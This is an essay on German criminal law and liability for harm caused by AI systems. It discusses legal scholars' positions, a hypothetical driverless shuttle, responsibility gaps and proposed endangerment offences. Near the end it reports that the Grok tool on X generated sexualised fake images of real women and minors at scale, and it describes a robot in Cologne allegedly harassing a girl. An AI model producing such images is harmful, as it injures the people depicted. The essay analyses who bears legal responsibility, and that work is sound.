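A case about leather spray did much to shape criminal product liability in Germany. Customers had fallen ill after using the spray, and in 1981 the company's managers decided at a special meeting not to recall it. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld their convictions, although nobody had identified the harmful substance. The court also held that a manager could not escape liability by arguing that the others would have voted against a recall anyway. Both points matter for AI, where a prosecutor may be able to show that a system caused an injury without being able to explain its output.

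Ibold starts with what the company had to do and then asks which individual was responsible for doing it. She does not think AI products are more dangerous in general, but their opacity makes the risks permanently harder to predict. Producers therefore have a greater duty to learn about risks, and may have to provide updates. Within the company, top management is responsible for everything. When managers delegate a task, they must still organise the work properly and obtain the necessary information. Ibold thinks AI can make this duty stricter.

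These duties are limited, however, because people who divide up work have to be able to rely on one another. Ibold would not blame employees for something their role did not require them to know and their training did not enable them to know. The more widely knowledge about an AI product is divided among people, the more often this will protect somebody. She accepts that it will sometimes leave no individual to blame.

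Kızılırmak focuses more on who had control, and when. As users lose control, he looks for the breach earlier, in the activation, production or design of the system. Operators must be more careful once a system starts to behave strangely, and must know it well enough to notice. If they could not have recognised the failure, they may rely on the technology, and he looks to the manufacturer instead. Kızılırmak and Ibold both require producers to research risks actively. He bases the duty more on the best available technology, while she gives more weight to legislation and to the division of work inside the company. Her approach suits a large manufacturer better, because the person with the power to stop a release may not be the one who understands the software.

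### A driverless shuttle after an update

Suppose a town runs driverless shuttle buses that brake sharply whenever a plastic bag blows across the road. A software company retrains the recognition system, and the manufacturer installs the update on Monday. On Thursday evening, in the rain, a bus fails to recognise a pedestrian behind a large umbrella and kills him.

The developer is the engineer who retrained the system. She had to test whether the update created new faults as well as whether it fixed the old one. Suppose she skipped the rain tests to meet a deadline. On Kızılırmak's approach, she could foresee the harm, because a bus that brakes less readily for bags may also brake less readily for people. If the law instead required her to foresee the particular error involving an umbrella, she would probably go free. She could have avoided the breach by running the tests, but it is harder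 to prove that skipping them caused the death. Engineers can replay the recorded scene with the old software, and if the old version brakes, the update caused the death. That still does not prove that the skipped tests would have revealed the problem, since they might not have included anyone with an umbrella.

A manager at the manufacturer, which is the producer here, approved the update. If the engineer had warned him about pedestrians in the rain and he released it anyway, the breach is obvious, and a prosecutor might even consider intent. If he heard nothing, he could normally rely on her, provided he had made sure that somebody tested updates properly and reported the results. A certificate for the old version would not help him much. He might argue that the buses have fewer accidents than human drivers, but under Rostalski's standard it would also matter whether an average driver would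 have seen the man.

His position would be worse if two other towns had reported near misses with pedestrians on Wednesday. He would then have had to warn the operators, stop the buses or restore the old software. Failing to do so would be a new breach, and much easier to link to the death, because stopping the buses would have prevented Thursday's accident.

The operator is the town's transport company, where a supervisor watches the buses from a control room. German law requires driverless vehicles to have such a supervisor, who can switch them off remotely. If the bus ran normally until a second before the collision, the supervisor could not have foreseen or avoided it. If passengers had complained on Wednesday that the bus passed dangerously close to people, the supervisor should have taken it out of service. But if nobody complained, no other town reported a problem, and the engineer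 had tested the update thoroughly in the rain without finding a fault, all three took due care and none of them is guilty.

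## Whether a responsibility gap exists and whether the law should close it

People use the term "responsibility gap" for three different situations, and an example by the Hanover criminal lawyer Susanne Beck can illustrate all of them. *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* describes a taxi driver who watches a film while his taxi drives itself. The sun shines on the white tarpaulin of a lorry standing across the road, and the sensors do not react. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and badly injures a pedestrian. The programmer had never thought of this possibility.

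### Three kinds of gap

An accident is blameless if everybody took due care, for example if the manufacturer tested the car in low sun with many kinds of vehicle and the law allowed the driver to look away. Matthias had this kind of case in mind. Nobody goes to prison for such an accident, and that is not a defect of the law. A legal system that punishes only culpable people has to leave blameless harm unpunished, whether the harm is caused by a learning system or by a healthy tree that falls in a storm.

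Suppose somebody at the manufacturer carelessly deleted the pictures of lorries in bright sun from the training data. Six people had access, and all deny it. Or suppose the culprit confesses, but no expert can tell whether the pictures would have made any difference. Both are cases of unproved fault. The court must acquit because of the standard of proof, just as it must when two burglary suspects blame each other and nothing shows which one did it. The law is defective here only if it lets firms run dangerous systems without recording who changed what.

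In the remaining situation, investigators know everything that happened. The training team used few pictures taken in low sun because it expected the sensor team to deal with glare. The sensor team made the sensors less sensitive to stop false alarms, and relied on the testers to notice any problem. The testers didn't know about either decision and tested mostly on overcast days. Each decision was a little careless at most, but together they left the car unable to detect the lorry. All three teams helped to cause the accident, but none of them could have seen the danger with what they knew.

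This scattered fault is the most plausible candidate for a legal defect, because Parliament can require in advance that someone check how the parts fit together. German law already partly does this by requiring managers to organise the work properly. If nobody was responsible for the whole system, the manager who allowed this may therefore be at fault. If the work was properly organised too, the harm was an accident for which nobody is to blame.

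### Rostalski's diagnosis of 2021

In her 2021 lecture on road safety, Rostalski noted new rules on civil liability for autonomous vehicles. For criminal law, she listed two problems on her slide without further explanation: the black box problem, followed by the word "Schuld?" (culpability?), and the absence of endangerment offences ("Fehlen von Gefährdungstatbeständen").

Because of the black box problem, developers may be unable to predict what an AI system will do, which makes it doubtful that they could have avoided harm from an accident. After the accident, experts may also be unable to explain the system's output, which makes it hard to prove that a particular mistake caused it. Rostalski's question mark seems to concern the first problem. On her own theory, the doubt should arise earlier, over whether there was a behavioural norm to break, so she may simply have used the more familiar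 word.

An endangerment offence (*Gefährdungsdelikt*) is the crime of creating a danger, whether or not harm follows. Drunk driving is the standard example. A driver who gets home safely has still committed the crime. Lawyers call it an abstract endangerment offence because the prosecutor does not have to show that anybody was at risk. A related German offence, endangering road traffic, requires that the driver actually put another person or valuable property in danger.

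Parliament wrote these traffic offences for human drivers, and a driverless car has no driver. This may be Rostalski's point. A manufacturer who sells a car with a camera that misses much of the road creates much the same danger as a drunk driver, but no corresponding traffic offence covers the sale.

### What a new offence would achieve

In a chapter on possible reforms, Milan Schäfer's Mainz dissertation considers an abstract endangerment offence for AI. Schiemann (2025), in *Milan Schäfer*, explains that this offence could punish misconduct by anyone involved in making an AI system, even if the misconduct led to no harm. In the case of Beck's taxi, the prosecutor would have to prove that a manager released the car without the required tests in low sun and knew or should have known this. Nobody would have to establish why the sensors failed or whether the tests would have saved the pedestrian.

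Such an offence would therefore help where fault is unproved because the link between the breach and the injury is in doubt. It would not help a court identify which of six employees deleted the pictures. It would also not cover blameless accidents, because a court would still have to find the accused culpable. Creating the missing offence would thus leave the other problem in Rostalski's lecture, the doubt about culpability, unresolved.

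The idea would fit her theory of crime, in which a person breaks the norm by acting dangerously, whether or not harm follows. But this connection is an inference, and she may only have been noting that such offences do not exist. In a podcast conversation a year earlier, she had complained about overregulation in biomedicine, so three words on a slide are weak evidence that she was calling for new crimes.

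Schäfer is sceptical of the offence, and Schiemann agrees with him because it would criminalise conduct so long before any harm. A developer could be convicted over a system that never hurt anyone. Drivers can also be convicted of drunk driving without hurting anyone, but drunk driving has killed people for a century in ways everyone understands, and society loses almost nothing by banning it.

Vagueness is a more serious problem, because the German constitution requires a statute to define a crime before anyone commits it. The courts treat every motorist with more than about 1.1 grams of alcohol per litre of blood as unfit to drive, but there is no comparable threshold for when a neural network is insufficiently tested. Beck wrote in 2020 that few standards existed for learning systems, and that some of the rules lawyers might use instead, such as a company's internal guidelines, mainly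 serve the company's interests. An offence that relied on such rules would give the industry a role in deciding what is criminal.

Beck also warns that the threat of punishment could deter people from researching, making or using systems whose benefits society wants. This is a good argument against a general offence of releasing dangerous AI, but a much weaker one against an offence of skipping one clearly prescribed test, because a careful company can avoid the risk of punishment by doing the test.

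A narrow offence of this kind seems the most defensible. Schäfer considers adapting existing traffic offences, including driving without a licence, to autonomous driving, but leaves the details to later work. A matching rule for manufacturers might punish putting a driverless car on the road without official approval. The duty would be clear, and a prosecutor could prove the breach from the files.

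### Diffusion of responsibility and the person at the screen

Beck thinks AI is different mainly because a machine now takes part in the decision itself. A user may give the final approval, but the system has already filtered out most of the options and pushed the user towards one of the rest. She does not think the number of people involved makes AI special, since many people also design and build ordinary machines, and criminal lawyers have dealt with that for decades.

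She cites Facebook content moderators, who had three seconds to decide whether a post was hate speech and saw it without any context. Drivers who only supervise a largely autonomous car are in a similar position, because they need an estimated 6 to 26 seconds to take over in an emergency. Regulators often demand a "human in the loop" who must confirm or can stop what the machine does, but Beck argues that this person sometimes has only a symbolic function. Blaming the taxi driver for every error the car makes would also defeat the purpose of the technology, since he would have to watch the road as closely as before, which is harder when there is nothing to do.

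Beck proposes that the harder it is for a person, psychologically or physically, to decide against the machine, the less readily a court should attribute the result to that person. Attribution remains possible if the person keeps meaningful control. The keywords of her later article in *Diffusion individueller rechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit beim Einsatz lernender Systeme*, Beck (2023), again include attribution and meaningful human control.

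Her argument is persuasive for moderators and drivers, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible, because somebody decided that three seconds were enough. Beck herself says that, depending on the circumstances, the right person to hold responsible may be the programmer or the producer rather than the human who made the last decision. She suggests that criminal liability could sometimes attach to bringing about a situation, or to a position of power, instead of to a specific act. This would require a major reconstruction of criminal law, which she leaves to Parliament and is not sure is possible. Punishing managers who create hopeless supervision jobs would come close to an endangerment offence, and it would be just as hard to say exactly what is forbidden.

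### How far existing law reaches

Beck expects that prosecutors will rarely be able to prove that a programmer, producer or user made a mistake. Schäfer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence und Strafrecht*, is much more confident in existing law. He applies it to manufacturers of deep neural networks, the systems to which the black box problem applies most clearly, and concludes that there are no serious "responsibility gaps".

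According to Schiemann's review, he sees little difficulty with causation, because the accident would not have happened if the manufacturer had not sold the car. Experts may be unable to reconstruct how the network reached its output, but the sale still led to the injury, even if they cannot explain exactly how.

He also sees little difficulty in showing that the breach made a difference to the outcome, even though nobody has built a better-trained car for comparison. He argues that a manufacturer may not sell a system that falls short of the required standard, so the accident should be compared with what would have happened if the car had not been on the road. The pedestrian would then have been unhurt. On his view, the link between breach and injury is missing only if the accident would have happened even without the system's mistake.

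This removes much of the supposed proof problem, but the result depends on how one describes what a careful manufacturer would have done. If the only breach was a missing test, the defence will argue that a careful manufacturer would have run the test, passed it and sold the same car. Schäfer examines both alternatives, and his solution works best when the car can be shown to have been too dangerous to sell. It works less well when nobody knows what the test would have shown.

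Beck also asks whether the machine's part in the decision may interrupt the attribution of the harm to a human. Schäfer answers that it cannot, because an AI system is not a responsible third party. He seems right about manufacturers, since the system's unpredictable output is the danger they had to control. But Beck's objection stands for a user with three seconds to react, because it rests on what the user could do and not on any responsibility of the machine.

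Schäfer admits one group of hard cases, which arises when a company divides up the work. An employee is careless during development but does not sell or use the system, or release the faulty contribution for the next stage. Presumably these cases are hard because the employee could not have stopped the product by withholding approval, so the prosecutor has to show what would have happened if the employee had worked properly. Schäfer accepts that a few such people will go unpunished. Schiemann asks whether they deserve punishment at all.

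### Punishing the company instead

If the fault lies somewhere in a company but nobody can find it, the obvious alternative is to punish the company. Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability* examines this option for the many countries that allow it. In Austria, for example, a company is liable if a manager commits a crime on its behalf, or if an employee does so and the management could have prevented it with due diligence.

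These rules attribute a human's wrong to the company, so they work poorly when the only apparent wrongdoer is a robot. Weigend therefore prefers to ask whether the company was badly organised. A company makes its own mistake if it lets a robot keep learning unsupervised, or uses one although it cannot predict that the robot will act safely. He compares the company to a dog owner, who cannot predict everything the dog will do but can train and watch it. Without such liability, he notes, firms might be tempted to replace employees with robots to escape the existing rules.

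Weigend would hold a company liable only if it controls the robot, benefits from its work and was at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising it. He rejects strict liability because it would discourage useful technology and, in Europe, conflict with basic ideas of criminal justice. His special rule would apply when nobody can trace the malfunction to a particular human, for instance because several causes coincided. It would cover many faults that are unproved or spread among several people, but not blameless accidents. Legislators would also have to decide which company is liable for a car, since one firm may have designed it, another written its software and a third put it on the road.

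Germany came closest to introducing corporate punishment with a 2020 bill, which according to Weigend failed because the governing parties disagreed. He lists Rostalski's article against it, "Neben der Spur" ("Off the Track"), among the works of critics who hold that corporate criminal liability violates fundamental principles of criminal law. These critics argue that a company can neither act nor make moral judgements, and that the burden of a fine falls on shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. It is less clear how much of this Rostalski argues herself, but the objection about moral judgement follows easily from her theory of norms, since a company is no better an addressee of norms than a robot.

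Weigend partly concedes the point. He says corporate liability comes from pragmatism about preventing crime, not from consistent legal thinking, and treats the choice as a matter of policy. In Germany the practical difference may be modest because companies can already be fined. The authorities don't have to establish which leading person was at fault, provided it is certain that one of them committed the breach. Fault spread among ordinary engineers under diligent management would still not lead to a fine, and anyone who shares Rostalski's view of culpability should accept that.

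### Leaving some harm unpunished

German lawyers call criminal law fragmentary, meaning that it is meant to cover only some harmful conduct and leave the rest to other branches of law. Schäfer relies on this idea when he accepts the few cases that existing law cannot cover. Weigend mentions a similar option, in which society accepts certain risks of AI and ensures that insurance compensates victims.

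Beck thinks compensation and better regulation belong in civil and public law, but doubts that they are enough. If a machine seriously injures somebody, a payment may not restore people's confidence that the rules still hold, and the victim may feel that money does not settle the matter. A court that convicts someone also tells the public that something wrong was done, more forcefully than an insurer's letter can. If the courts stop convicting anyone in such cases, she argues, society needs another way to express this.

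That is a good reason to punish people who did something wrong, but a poor one to look for a defendant after a blameless accident, because a conviction would then mislead the public. Investigators would address much of Beck's concern by openly establishing what happened and saying plainly if nobody was careless. Her argument has more weight when a fault exists but cannot be proved, because the victim knows that somebody was careless and that the company's internal structure protects that person. That is a good reason to demand better records, even if Parliament creates no new offence.

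### The robot in Cologne

In October 2026 a video from central Cologne showed a robot about 1.20 metres tall walking into a girl from behind and making thrusting movements. According to RTL's *Roboter soll 16-Jährige begrapscht haben* (2026), the girl was 16, and the police seized the robot and began to investigate whether somebody had controlled it remotely. Lawyers and ethicists discussed the case widely, and Euronews' *Sexuelle Belästigung durch Roboter* (2026) reported that they agreed the machine was not to blame.

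Rostalski commented on the case in an interview in the Walsroder Zeitung's *Sexuelle Belästigung durch Roboter?* (2026). She noted that the robot's owner, a 16-year-old streamer, described the contact as an accident, while the girl said the robot had touched her deliberately. Rostalski would not treat either version as established until a court had decided. The police seemed to be following the girl's account, and if it was true, Rostalski thought there was a good case that somebody had committed offences, in particular insult and sexual harassment.

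This case doesn't reveal a new kind of gap. If somebody steered the robot into the girl, that person used it as a tool and is the direct perpetrator under Schäfer's general rule, which covers anyone who uses an AI system to harm others. Lawyers might still dispute whether a robot's touch meets the statute's definition of sexual harassment. If it was an accident, neither offence applies, because both require intent. If the robot moved by itself, the police would have to find out what instructions it had and what its owner expected it to do. They may find the answers in the recordings and the seized robot. If they don't, the case will fail for lack of proof, as many cases without robots do.

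### The images made with Grok

The other case of 2026 involves far more people. *KI ohne Verantwortung?* (Beck and Nussbaum 2026) describes how Grok, the AI tool built into Elon Musk's platform X, produced sexualised fake images of real women and minors on a massive scale within a few days, and how X spread them. The users who requested the images are the first people at fault. They acted intentionally, and the learning system does not excuse them, though thousands of anonymous users are hard to find.

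Beck and Nussbaum see more than individual misconduct. The same company could generate the images, distribute them and design the tool, and they name Musk as its central decision-maker. This is almost the reverse of Beck's older problem, in which responsibility was spread over many firms and engineers, because someone at the top could have switched the function off. Beck and Nussbaum consider it an open question how far criminal law reaches the private operators of such infrastructure.

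The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* reports on a study led by the computer scientist Steffen Herbold, which found that technology companies can also be prosecuted under German law if they tolerate abuse. Since German courts cannot convict a company, this presumably means prosecuting the people who run it and perhaps fining the company. Once the first reports had come in, managers could not claim that the output was unforeseeable, and their position would resemble that of the managers in the leather spray case.

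The period before the first reports is harder. A manager who launches an image generator without adequate safeguards may be careless, but the offences that protect people from such images generally require intent. The person at fault might therefore be easy to identify and still go unpunished. A narrowly drafted endangerment offence could change that, for example by punishing anyone who releases such a tool without testing whether it will undress a child in a photograph.
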